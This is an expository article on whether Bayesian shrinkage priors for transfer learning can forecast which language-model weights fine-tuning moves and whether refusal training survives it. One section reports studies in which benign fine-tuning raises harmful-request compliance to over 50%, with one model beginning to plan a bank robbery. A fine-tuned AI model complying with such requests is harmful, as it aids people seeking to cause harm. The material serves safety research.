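# Do sparse-deviation shrinkage priors predict which weights fine-tuning changes, and whether safety tuning survives?

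## What do shrinkage priors have to do with fine-tuning and safety?

Transfer learning means starting a new task from a model that already performs a related one. It helps when data are plentiful for the old task and scarce for the new one. A model here is a long list of adjustable numbers, which statisticians call parameters and machine-learning engineers usually call weights. In *A Bayesian shrinkage estimator for transfer learning*, Abba, Williams and Reich (2024) proposed estimating the new parameters by pulling them toward the old ones, which statisticians call shrinkage. Their method assumes either that most parameters are the same in both tasks, or that all of them may differ but only by a small total amount. The analyst expresses each assumption as a prior, a probability distribution written down before seeing the new data.

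Language models go through a similar two-step process. A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and a customer then trains it further on their own data. If the statisticians' assumptions also held for language models, they might indicate which weights the customer's training will change, and perhaps whether the refusals will survive it. Abba and colleagues did not propose this. Their results concern estimation, and extending them to safety is a hypothesis.

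### Weights and deviations

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. Llama-3.1-8B, which many of the experiments use, has about eight billion weights.

The source model provides the starting weights, and here it is usually the safety-tuned model. The target model is the one wanted for the new task, usually the model after the customer's training. The deviation, δ, is the target's weights minus the source's, with one number per weight. For example, a weight of 0.50 in the source and 0.53 in the target has a deviation of 0.03.

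A deviation is sparse if most of its entries are zero or nearly zero and a few are large. It is norm-bounded if its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, stays under some limit. These properties are different, since changing one weight by 1 and changing each of 10,000 weights by 0.01 both produce a deviation of length 1, but only the first is sparse.

### How models acquire refusals and lose them

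A model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train it further, often in three stages, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for one openly documented recipe. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example prompts with responses and raises the probability of those responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts probability toward the preferred one. Unlike older methods, DPO doesn't need a separate reward model trained on human rankings to score the answers (*Large Language Models*, 2026). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance against the known solution of a maths problem. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced RLVR, with a training objective that also subtracts a penalty when the model's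 output probabilities drift from those of a reference model. The penalty applies to outputs, so the weights can change in any way that keeps the outputs similar.

Safety tuning is training of this kind that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and otherwise act as its developer intends. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, for example, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on about 10,000 harmful prompts, each paired with an explicit refusal. Downstream fine-tuning is any later training on a user's own task, and it can use any of the same methods.

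Fine-tuning can also vary in how many weights it changes. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin, trained matrices to some of the weight matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights, a LoRA of rank 16 trains one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, which together contain 131,072 numbers. Adding their product generally changes every entry in the full matrix, so a LoRA deviation can be described with relatively few numbers without being sparse in the sense above.

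To measure safety, researchers send the model harmful test requests and measure the share it answers. This share is called the attack success rate, even when no one is attacking the model. A judge, now usually another language model, decides whether each answer counts as unsafe.

Training on harmless data can weaken refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all on ordinary public datasets. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% before fine-tuning and between 53.5% and 84.4% after full fine-tuning on general instruction data, depending on the dataset and random seed. LoRA on the same datasets raised compliance less, to between 34.0% and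 59.0%, though those runs also used a different learning rate. Two language models judged the answers, with no human check. They agreed on 93.3% of the answers after full fine-tuning, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a jump from under 1% to over 50% is far too large to be judging error.

The dataset doesn't have to be large either. Guo and colleagues saw refusals collapse after 100 harmless examples. The content of the data matters a good deal. In Cao and colleagues' runs, maths word problems left refusal mostly intact, except in OLMo-2-13B, where they raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. The training method may also matter, since *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RLVR maintains safety guardrails. A customer about to fine-tune a model would like to know in advance which outcome to expect.

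### A prior is a penalty

Bayesian statistics combines a prior with a likelihood. The prior gives the probability of each possible value of an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, which is the probability of each value given the data.

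One weight is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose its source value is 0.50 and the target data, taken alone, favour 0.80. The raw deviation is then z = 0.30. Suppose also that this figure is noisy, with a standard error s of 0.10. The analyst expects the two tasks to be similar and gives δ a Gaussian prior, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation τ = 0.10. The likelihood is proportional to exp(−(z − δ)²/2s²) and the prior to exp(−δ²/2τ²). The most probable value of δ makes their product as large as possible, which is the same as making the negative logarithm of the product as small as possible:

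(z − δ)²/2s² + δ²/2τ²

The left-hand term measures misfit to the target data. The right-hand term penalizes the square of the deviation from the source. The minimum is at δ = z·τ²/(τ² + s²), which is 0.15 here, so the estimated weight is 0.65, halfway between the source and the data. A narrower prior would move the estimate closer to the source value of 0.50.

Now replace the bell curve with a Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to exp(−|δ|/b). It has a sharp point at zero, and its tails fall away more slowly than a Gaussian's. The same steps lead to

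(z − δ)²/2s² + |δ|/b

and the penalty is now the absolute value of the deviation. The solution takes s²/b off the size of z and stops at zero. With b = 0.10 that means taking off 0.10, so the raw deviation of 0.30 becomes 0.20. The two priors part company on small deviations. A raw value of 0.05 shrinks to 0.025 under the Gaussian prior and to exactly zero under the Laplace prior. A squared penalty scales everything down in proportion, while an absolute-value penalty deletes the small changes and keeps the large ones, less a fixed amount.

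Statisticians have long used both penalties, under the names ridge and lasso, and *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) gives the general rule that the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior. The Laplace prior produces zeros only in the single most probable value, while the full posterior still spreads its probability over nonzero deviations. Abba and colleagues chose the horseshoe prior for sparse deviations and the penalised complexity prior for norm-bounded ones. These are related to the Laplace and Gaussian priors but are more elaborate.

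With many weights, the penalties add up. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, write the Gaussian version for any starting point as ½λ(β − μ)ᵀP(β − μ). Here β is the list of parameters, μ the list of values to shrink toward, λ the overall strength of the pull, and P a matrix that can make the pull stronger for some parameters than for others. If μ is the source model's weights, β − μ is the deviation. They also state that the pull reduces bias only if μ is closer to the truth than the estimate would have been without the pull.

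### Fisher information

The length of a deviation counts every weight alike, but a model's behaviour depends on some weights far more than on others. Fisher information is a measure of how strongly a small weight change alters the model's output probabilities. It is a matrix, F, with one row and one column per weight. An entry on the diagonal gives the sensitivity to one weight by itself, and an entry off the diagonal shows how changes to two weights reinforce or cancel each other. For a small change Δ in the weights, the change in the output probabilities is approximately

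½ΔᵀFΔ

which is half the sum, over all pairs of weights i and j, of FᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ. The quantity it approximates is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Suppose a model has two weights, with diagonal entries of 100 and 1 and off-diagonal entries of zero. Moving the first, more sensitive weight by 0.1 has an effect of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving the second by the same amount has an effect of 0.005, which is a hundred times smaller.

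The matrix for eight billion weights is too large to write down, so researchers simplify it. In *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025) studied how much harm comes from storing weights with fewer bits. They dropped the off-diagonal entries and averaged the diagonal within each block of weights. The averages varied substantially from block to block. If they had all been equal, the formula would have reduced to a constant times the squared length of Δ, and measuring distance from the source would have been enough.

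The result also depends on the prompts used to compute F. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use prompts that test a particular safety behaviour, so ½ΔᵀFΔ approximates the loss of that behaviour. Their derivation assumes that the model already behaves exactly as its developer wants before fine-tuning, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. The approximation also worsens as the weight change grows.

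### Three claims

Treating the success of these priors in statistics as evidence about safety would conflate three claims that need separate evidence.

The estimation claim is that shrinking toward a source gives good estimates of the target's parameters. Abba and colleagues support it with a theorem about estimating many averages from noisy data, with simulations, and with one neural network test that refitted only the last layer. The location claim is that the same priors describe how fine-tuning changes a language model, including which weights it moves. The safety claim is that we can tell from this description whether refusal survives.

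A prior can be useful without describing the world accurately, so the estimation claim can be true while the location claim is false. Some cosmologists objected to using an absolute-value penalty to fill gaps in maps of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, because they said it assumes a Laplace distribution where the standard theory has a Gaussian one. Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2013) replied in *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* that using the penalty doesn't imply that assumption. Their best example is compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. If the signal is sparse enough, an absolute-value penalty can recover it exactly, even though a Laplace prior describes it badly, because most of the signal's entries are zero and a Laplace distribution practically never generates an exact zero.

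The estimates a prior produces don't follow that prior, even when it is correct. In the one-weight example, if the true deviations follow the Gaussian prior, the estimates, z/2, have half the variance of the true deviations.

Ordinary SFT also lacks the shrinkage built into the Bayesian estimator. It minimises prediction error on the training examples, and its objective has no term for the deviation. A prior with the same width for every weight could correctly predict how many weights change a lot without predicting which ones.

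The safety claim also requires the matrix P in the Gaussian penalty ½λδᵀPδ to be related to the matrix F in the Fisher approximation ½δᵀFδ. The two expressions are easy to confuse because they have the same algebraic form, but P encodes how far the analyst expected each weight to move, while F measures how much the movement affects refusal. If the matrices are unrelated, a prior could describe the deviation perfectly without predicting the damage to refusal.

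Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets with the same LoRA setup, using 200 steps and 1,600 examples each time. After training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the model began planning a bank robbery when asked to help with one, but it still refused after training on maths word problems. A prior fixed before anyone had seen either dataset would have given the same forecast for both runs. Even runs of the same model on the same data, differing only in random seed, ended a median of 5 points apart in harmful compliance, and as many as 26.

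## How does the Bayesian method shrink a target model toward its source?

Abba and colleagues worked out their estimator on the normal-means problem, a much simpler model than a neural network. It has p unknown averages, and each data point is one noisy reading of all p. For example, a biologist might want to estimate the average activity of 10,000 genes in a rare tissue, with a single sample of that tissue and about 63,000 samples of a common one. Each parameter is measured directly, so we can trace exactly what a prior does to each one.

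### Two stages and one difference

Let β₁ be the true source averages and β₂ the true target averages. There are n₁ source readings and n₂ target readings, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The aim is to estimate β₂.

The first stage estimates β₁ by the plain sample averages of the source data, Ȳ₁. The second stage estimates the deviation δ = β₂ − β₁ and adds it to Ȳ₁. For parameter j, the evidence about δ_j is the observed difference between the two sample averages:

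Z_j = Ȳ₂j − Ȳ₁j

This estimate has variance σ_n² = σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) around the true δ_j. In the gene example, σ_n is almost exactly σ because nearly all the noise comes from the single target sample. Thirty target samples would reduce σ_n to about 0.18σ.

If the analyst uses Z_j as the estimate of the deviation δ_j, the target estimate is Ȳ₁j + Z_j = Ȳ₂j, which doesn't depend on the source data. Setting δ_j to zero instead gives Ȳ₁j, which doesn't depend on the target data. A prior on δ_j leads to an estimate between the two.

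The second stage needs only the source estimates and their uncertainty, so the method can be used when privacy rules prevent access to the source data. A customer who has a language model's weights but not its training data is in a similar position, but has no uncertainty estimate for each weight.

### The horseshoe prior for sparse deviations

Suppose most entries of δ are exactly zero and a few are large. A single bell curve describes this badly. If it is narrow it flattens the large differences, and if it is wide it lets the noise through. The horseshoe prior gives each parameter a bell curve of its own width:

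δ_j ~ Normal(0, λ_j²τ²σ_n²), with λ_j ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1)

All parameters share the global scale τ, and a small τ pulls all of them toward zero. Each parameter j also has its own local scale λ_j, drawn from a half-Cauchy distribution. The density is proportional to 1/(1 + λ²) for positive λ, which falls off very slowly. Half of all draws are below 1, but about 6% are above 10 and 2% above 30. These rare large draws allow a few parameters to stay far from zero even when τ is small.

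For given λ_j and τ the calculation is the same as for a single weight with a Gaussian prior. The estimate of δ_j is (1 − κ_j)Z_j, where

κ_j = 1/(1 + λ_j²τ²)

is the shrinkage factor, the share of the observed difference that the estimate discards. Take τ = 0.1. With λ_j = 1, the product λ_j²τ² is 0.01, so κ_j is 0.99 and the estimate keeps about 1% of the observed difference. With λ_j = 10 it keeps half. With λ_j = 30 the product is 9, and it keeps 90%.

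Because λ_j is unknown, the method averages over all its possible values, weighting each by how well it accounts for Z_j. A large observed difference makes a large λ_j more plausible, which reduces the shrinkage. The share of the difference kept therefore rises steadily with |Z_j| and approaches 1. The last column below shows the average computed numerically for τ = 0.1. The other columns show the Gaussian and Laplace priors, each with a width of one σ_n. All figures are in units of σ_n.

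| Observed difference | Gaussian estimate | Laplace estimate | Horseshoe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The horseshoe estimate shrinks a difference of 1 by more than 90% but a difference of 5 by only about 10%. Unlike the Laplace estimate, it makes small differences close to zero but not exactly zero, because it is the posterior average rather than the most probable value.

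The horseshoe prior is named for the shape of the prior density of κ_j when τ = 1, which is high near 0 and 1 and low in between. Under this prior, a parameter is likely to be either left almost unchanged (κ_j near 0) or shrunk almost completely (κ_j near 1).

Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, worked out how τ relates to the number of parameters that escape shrinkage. They sum the share kept, 1 − κ_j, over all parameters and call the total the effective number of nonzero coefficients. In the scaling used here, the expected share per parameter is τ/(1 + τ). With τ = 0.1, that is about 9%, so the expected total for 10,000 parameters is about 909.

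The formula gives the number of parameters that differ but doesn't identify them. All the λ_j have the same distribution, so the prior is exchangeable, meaning it treats all parameters alike before the target data arrive. The Z_j then show which parameters differ.

Van der Pas, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2014) proved in *The Horseshoe Estimator* that if q of the p differences are nonzero, the best τ is roughly q/p. In practice q is unknown. One option is to estimate τ from the data by maximum likelihood, but the estimate can collapse to zero when very few parameters differ, so statisticians keep it above 1/p. Another is to give τ a half-Cauchy prior too. Piironen and Vehtari object to the usual scale of 1 because it puts half the prior probability above τ = 1, where the expected share kept is more than 50%, which fits poorly with a belief that the deviation is sparse. They recommend guessing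 the number of nonzero parameters and setting the scale to match.

### What the theorem guarantees

Abba and colleagues' main theoretical result, Theorem 2, describes the expected squared error of the target estimate, summed over all p parameters, as p grows without limit and with one target reading. The theorem has four conditions.

The number of source readings must grow faster than the number of parameters, so that the total error in the source averages, pσ²/n₁, goes to zero. The share of parameters that differ, q/p, must also go to zero. The analyst must set τ to q/p or to a higher power of it. Finally, every real difference must be at least

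√(2σ_n² log(p/q))

in size, where log is the natural logarithm. With p = 10,000 and q = 1,585, a combination that the simulations also use, this minimum is about 1.9σ_n.

Under these conditions the total error is at most about σ_n² q log(p/q), compared with σ_n² p without shrinkage. In the example, these are about 2,900 and 10,000 in units of σ_n². Someone who knew in advance which 1,585 parameters differ could reduce the error to 1,585 in the same units by measuring those and copying the rest from the source. The extra factor of log(p/q) arises because the method must also identify which parameters differ.

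The bound in Theorem 2 is safer to read as a rate of growth than as an exact figure, because its constant is 1, and no estimator can have a worst-case constant below 2 for sparse vectors in general. The proof relies on a result by van der Pas and colleagues, who showed that the horseshoe's worst-case error grows in proportion to q log(p/q), with a constant of at most 4 when τ = q/p.

A smaller lemma shows that the total error is less than the sum of the errors from the two stages. If a source average is 0.1 too high, the observed difference is 0.1 too low, so adding the two cancels part of the error.

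The minimum size matters most when applying the theorem to other settings. A real difference of half a σ_n looks just like noise, so the horseshoe removes nearly all of it. Piironen and Vehtari show this effect in a small simulation with 400 parameters, of which 20 are nonzero and equal in size. They varied that size from 1 to 10 and found the largest errors near 3.5 noise standard deviations, where a signal is just about detectable. Below that point, the estimator shrinks real signals too heavily. Lai, Madrid Padilla and Gu (2024) note in *Bayesian Transfer Learning for Enhanced Estimation and Inference* that the horseshoe's 95% intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time for coefficients of moderate size.

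The theorem therefore covers a deviation with a few clear changes and exact zeros elsewhere, but not one made of thousands of changes that are each smaller than the noise, even if their sum is large.

### A prior for deviations of limited size

For that second kind of deviation, Abba and colleagues drop the local scales. They assume only that the length of δ is below some unknown limit, and give every entry the same bell curve:

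δ ~ Normal(0, τ²I)

Here I is the identity matrix, so the entries are independent and share one variance. Every observed difference shrinks by the same proportion. The estimate is the average of the two pooled datasets if τ is zero, and the average of the target data alone if τ is very large.

The method gives τ a penalised complexity prior, a type of prior that Simpson and others introduced in 2017. It starts from a simple base model, in this case τ = 0, where the target equals the source. The analyst then measures how far a model with a larger τ lies from the base model and assigns lower probability to larger distances.

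The distance is a scaled version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under the base model, the prior for one target parameter is a bell curve around the source average with variance σ²/n₁. With τ above zero, the variance grows to σ²/n₁ + τ². Let τ̃² = τ²/(σ²/n₁), so that the variance has grown by a factor of 1 + τ̃². The divergence between two bell curves with the same centre depends only on this factor, and equals ½(τ̃² − log(1 + τ̃²)) per parameter. Doubling it and taking the square root gives the distance

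d = √(τ̃² − log(1 + τ̃²))

and d receives an exponential prior with rate λ (a single constant here, unrelated to the λ_j of the horseshoe). For τ̃² = 1 the distance is 0.55, for τ̃² = 10 it is 2.8, and for τ̃² = 100 it is 9.8. With λ = 1, the probability that d exceeds a given value x is e^(−x), which leaves a 6% chance that τ̃² is above 10 and less than one chance in 10,000 that it is above 100.

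τ̃ measures τ relative to the standard error of the source averages, so a deviation of fixed size counts as a bigger departure when there are more source data. The analyst can loosen the prior by lowering λ. Like the horseshoe, this prior treats all parameters alike before the data are observed, but unlike the horseshoe, it also shrinks them all alike afterwards.

### How well the estimators did in simulations

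For the sparse case, Abba and colleagues drew each source average at random between −3 and 3. They then changed q of the p parameters by adding differences drawn from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each combination of settings and recorded the mean squared error per parameter.

The main competitor was Trans-Lasso, a method for sparse differences that Li, Cai and Li introduced in *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2020). With 10,000 parameters, 1,585 real differences, one target reading and plentiful source data, the error was 0.36 for the horseshoe, 0.40 for Trans-Lasso and 1.00 for the unshrunk target averages. With 100 parameters, the error was 0.76 for the horseshoe and 0.82 for Trans-Lasso, a slightly wider gap, even though 40 of the parameters differed and the deviation was therefore hardly sparse.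 With 30 target readings, all the methods had errors of 0.03 or less, leaving little room for improvement.

Conditions in the simulations were favourable because a typical difference was five times the noise, and only about one in a thousand fell below the theorem's minimum of 1.9σ_n. The simulations confirm that the horseshoe works when real differences are well above the noise, but they don't test it on differences near the limit of detection.

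The amount of source data made little difference in the sparse case. With fewer source readings than parameters, the horseshoe's error at p = 10,000 was 0.35, practically unchanged. Source data was not really scarce even then, because each source average still used about 1,585 readings.

Changing the first stage, however, greatly increased the error. When the simulation replaced the plain source averages with James–Stein estimates, which shrink all averages slightly toward zero, the horseshoe's error at p = 100 rose from 0.62 to 13.03. The paper explains this by saying that a biased source estimate puts most of the prior's mass in the wrong place. That is a sensible warning in general, but it can't explain so large an increase. With the settings described, the James–Stein formula would change each source average by about 0.3%, far less than the noise. One would expect an error above 10 if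 the method missed the real differences altogether, so a fault in the computation seems at least as likely.

In the bounded case, every parameter differed between source and target. With plentiful source data, the penalised complexity prior had the lowest error of the methods compared. At p = 100 with one target reading, its error was 0.61, against 0.92 for a James–Stein estimate from the target data alone. With n₁ = p, which Abba and colleagues treat as a shortage of source data, the transfer estimate did worse than the target-only estimate, with an error of 1.08 against 0.92. With 30 target readings the gap widened, to 0.66 against 0.18. They conclude that all transfer methods need abundant source data in the bounded case.

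This limits the remark in their discussion that with their estimator "we run no risk of negative transfer". Negative transfer means doing worse than with the target data alone. The remark is about the sparse case, where it follows from Theorem 2 if the theorem's conditions hold. Their bounded-case results show that shrinking toward a source can do harm under different conditions.

However, the errors reported for the bounded case are lower than should be possible. The differences in that simulation had a typical size of 3 per parameter, against noise of 1, so the lowest average error any method could reach is about 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, even if it knew the source averages exactly. The reported error is 0.61, and only 0.29 for p = 10,000. Some detail of the simulation must differ from its description, so the bounded-case figures should be given less weight than the sparse ones.

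The possibility of harm doesn't depend on them, though. Suppose the true difference is 3, the noise is 1 and the analyst fixes τ at 1. The estimate keeps half of the observed difference, so it is off by 1.5 on average and its expected squared error is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, compared with 1 when using the target data alone. A method that learns τ from the data can correct such a mistake, but only with enough data to show that the guess was wrong.

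### Refitting the last layer of a neural network

Abba and colleagues also tried both priors on a neural network that predicts a material's band gap, the energy difference between its highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electronic states. The band gap governs how well the material conducts electricity. The source data were 62,000 molecules, and the target data were molecular crystals, whose band gaps take much more computation to calculate.

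They first trained the whole network on the source molecules. They then froze everything except the output layer's 512 weights and refitted those on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 crystals. The refitted weights were less than 0.1% of the network, since there are more than 500,000 connections between the last two hidden layers alone.

Freezing every layer except the output layer makes the problem a linear regression. The last hidden layer turns each crystal into 512 features, collected in a matrix X, and the prediction is a weighted sum of them. The second stage models the true band gap minus the source model's prediction as Xδ plus noise. The noise term also includes the uncertainty in the source weights. The table shows the mean squared error on 20,000 test crystals.

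| Target crystals | Norm-bounded prior | Horseshoe prior | Least squares, no prior | Network trained on target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Both priors helped when data were scarcest, at 500 crystals, even though that comparison slightly favored the target-only network, whose starting values came from 5,000 crystals because it was too hard to train on 500. By 2,000 crystals, the horseshoe had fallen marginally behind least squares and well behind the target-only network.

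The norm-bounded prior beat the sparse one at every sample size. The paper suggests that this could be because all 512 features are functions of the same original description of the molecule, so their effects change by similar amounts from one task to the other. If so, the deviation in this layer may not have been sparse. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't report the fitted deviations, but it is plausible because a network's features overlap heavily and a change in the task can spread over many of them.

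The table also lacks error bars, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it. The theorem covers the normal-means problem, where each δ_j has its own measurement. In a regression with correlated features, different combinations of weight changes can explain the residuals almost equally well. Even so, this is the only test of the two priors on a real network, and the sparse prior performed worse. The test covered only one layer of a materials model, so it doesn't show whether language models' updates are sparse.

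### A prior on predictions instead of weights

Two years earlier, the same statisticians had worked on a whole deep network in *A penalized complexity prior for deep Bayesian transfer learning* (Abba, Williams and Reich, 2022). They chose not to formulate beliefs about single weights because the weights of a deep network are not identifiable and have no inherent meaning.

A parameter is identifiable if the model's behaviour determines its value. The weights of a neural network usually aren't identifiable. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes many weights but no predictions. With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs through and sets negative ones to zero, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it also leaves predictions unchanged. Two networks can therefore have very different weights and make identical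 predictions, so there is no obvious basis for saying that a particular weight will probably change by less than 0.01.

Abba and colleagues penalise the divergence between the source and target models' predictions, because predictions have a meaning. The weights in each layer i still get a normal prior centred on their source values, with variance τ_i = τ̃c_i, where τ̃ is the overall flexibility and the shares c_i add up to 1. The analyst uses the divergence to decide how large τ̃ is likely to be.

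For a deep network this divergence has no exact formula. The method therefore approximates the network as a linear function of its weights near the source weights, which is reasonable for small changes. The effect of a layer's variance on the output is then τ_i times the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to that layer's weights, so layers whose weights strongly influence the output contribute more to the divergence. Averaging over the target inputs and taking the square root gives a distance d, which uses the same function x − log(1 + x) as the normal-means case and again has an exponential prior. Across 50 simulated datasets, the true divergence closely followed the intended distribution near zero, and over the whole range when the penalty was strong.

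For a model with Gaussian output noise, the squared gradients in this prior are, up to a constant, the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix. The prior therefore accounts for how much a weight change affects the model's output, unlike the plain norm-bounded prior. It does so only layer by layer, because all weights within a layer share one variance. The squared gradients are averaged over inputs from the target task, so a change that affected the model only on other inputs would add nothing to the penalty.

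In a simulation with 1,000 source observations and 30 to 70 target observations, the method did well when the tasks were similar. With identical tasks and 30 target observations, its prediction error was 1.09, against 1.85 for a Bayesian network that ignored the source. When the tasks were very different, it lost its advantage, and with 70 target observations its error was 1.42, against 1.22 without transfer. That gap is well outside the standard errors of 0.04 and 0.08. This is clearer evidence of negative transfer than the bounded-case simulation provides, and the negative transfer occurred even though the prior was designed to let the target model move away from an unhelpful source.

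For the band-gap data, this earlier study used a network with two hidden layers and an output layer, and the prior gave each layer an expected one-third share of the flexibility. After fitting, the average shares were 0.05 for each hidden layer and 0.90 for the output layer. The hidden layers had stayed close to the source, while the output layer had moved away from it. The method located the change at the level of whole layers, but it learned the location from the target data, not the prior.

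### Other estimators built on sparse differences

Trans-Lasso handles several sources at once. It first fits a Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, to the target data pooled with the useful sources. It then estimates the deviation by fitting a second Lasso to what the first leaves unexplained in the target data. Li and colleagues assume that the target coefficients are sparse, which the horseshoe method doesn't require, and their method needs the raw source data. Since it is usually unclear which sources are useful, Trans-Lasso combines candidate estimates from different selections of sources. Under mild conditions, the result is not much worse than a Lasso on the target data alone, however misleading the sources are.

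Lai and colleagues' method, TRADER, centres a horseshoe prior on a weighted average of several source estimates. They noticed that a source can be informative even when it is far from the target. If every target coefficient is exactly twice the source coefficient, the two sets point in the same direction, yet the deviation equals the source, so it is just as long and no sparser. TRADER therefore rescales each source to the target's length and gives more weight to sources that point in a similar direction to the target. Rescaling uses up some of the target data, because they set aside a third of it to estimate the scale.

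They also criticise the single-source horseshoe method for requiring individual-level data and being confined to the normal-means model. The first criticism seems mistaken, because the second stage uses only source estimates and their uncertainty. The second fairly describes the theory, although the band-gap test did use the priors in a regression.

BLAST, which Jamshidian and Telesca (2025) describe in *Bayesian Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Adaptive Shrinkage*, estimates the source coefficients and the target's deviation from them together instead of in two stages. Both get shrinkage priors. In the horseshoe version, the deviation must have a smaller global scale than the source coefficients, so that it is sparser. Each source also has an on–off indicator, which the algorithm updates along with the other parameters, so a source that doesn't fit gradually loses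 influence. In simulations with ten candidate sources, BLAST had lower errors than Trans-Lasso when many of the sources were informative.

Wycoff, Arab and Singh (2025) point out in *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* that two-stage methods typically ignore the uncertainty in the source estimates and cannot later remove a source that turns out to be harmful. These weaknesses are the reason to estimate everything together. The first is a minor problem for the horseshoe method in the normal-means problem, because σ_n² includes the source noise. The second applies in full, because the method has only one source and its only protection is that τ can grow when the target data contradict that source.

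## What could such a prior predict about fine-tuning, and does fine-tuning follow its logic?

Suppose a statistician expects fine-tuning to change 20% of a model's eight billion weights. The simplest prior for this belief is the spike-and-slab prior. *Horseshoe Regularization for Machine Learning in Complex and Deep Models* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the traditional choice for sparse problems. Under this prior, each weight's deviation from its starting value is exactly zero with some fixed probability, here 80%, and otherwise comes from a bell curve. If the 20% is right, the number of changed weights will be 1.6 billion, give or take about 36,000. The prior therefore gives a very precise forecast of how many weights will change, but only a 20% chance of change for any particular weight.

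The horseshoe and norm-bounded priors have the same limitation because they are also exchangeable. Shuffling the entries of δ doesn't change its prior probability, so every weight is equally likely to be among those that move most. Before any target data arrive, neither kind of prior can predict which weights will move, although a sparse-deviation prior can predict how many will change noticeably and a norm-bounded prior can predict how far the weights will move in total.

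Even with the target data, the prior adds little information about which parameters change. In the normal-means problem of Abba and colleagues, the horseshoe shrinks large observed differences less than small ones, but it applies the same rule to every parameter, so the ranking of the differences never changes. When features are correlated, the ranking can change, but only because of the target data. For a language model, the closest equivalent of an observed difference is the weight change itself, which is unknown until training ends.

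### Forecasting how far the weights move

Predicting only how far the weights move can still be useful, because that distance varies greatly between training stages. According to *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026), a released DPO stage moves the weights by between 0.01% and 0.1% of their norm, an SFT stage by roughly 10%, and a stretch of pretraining by about a third. Knowing only the kind of training would therefore be enough to choose a sensible width for a norm-bounded prior.

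*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) estimates the prior's width from the fine-tuning data before training starts. It puts a Gaussian prior on the entries of LoRA's two thin matrices, which gives every entry of their product the same variance, θ. A single weight change affects all the examples, so the source model's errors on different examples are correlated. For two examples, the expected product of the errors is about θ times the inner product of their gradients, and a least-squares fit over all pairs gives θ. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a θ of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a deviation with a typical length of 0.41.

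The same equations could in principle give each adapted matrix its own θ, which would roughly predict where fine-tuning changes the weights. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues report that noise dominates those estimates at typical sample sizes, so they use one value for all matrices. They also judge the method by how well the fine-tuned models predict labels, and don't compare θ with how far ordinary training moves the weights.

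To predict which weights fine-tuning will change, a prior needs different widths for different weights, though its predictions can still be wrong. The Gaussian prior in *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) is centred on the pretrained weights and takes its covariance from the curvature of the pretraining loss. It is narrow for weights that the pretraining task depends on and wide for the rest, as in elastic weight consolidation, a well-known penalty against forgetting. *Spike-and-slab shrinkage priors for structurally sparse Bayesian neural networks* (Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti, 2023) lets the prior probability of keeping a neuron differ from layer to layer, but its aim is to make networks smaller, and it shrinks toward zero instead of toward a source model.

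### Three exact solutions to a two-weight problem

A prior might still describe fine-tuning if training behaved like the Bayesian estimator. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. For the input x = (2, 1), its prediction is too low by 1. Changing the weights by δ = (δ₁, δ₂) raises the prediction by 2δ₁ + δ₂, so every deviation with 2δ₁ + δ₂ = 1 fits the data point exactly.

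Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Every step from the source is a multiple of (2, 1), and training ends at (0.4, 0.2), the exact solution closest to the source in straight-line distance. An absolute-value penalty instead favours the solution with the smallest sum of absolute changes. That solution is (0.5, 0), which changes only the first weight because its input is larger.

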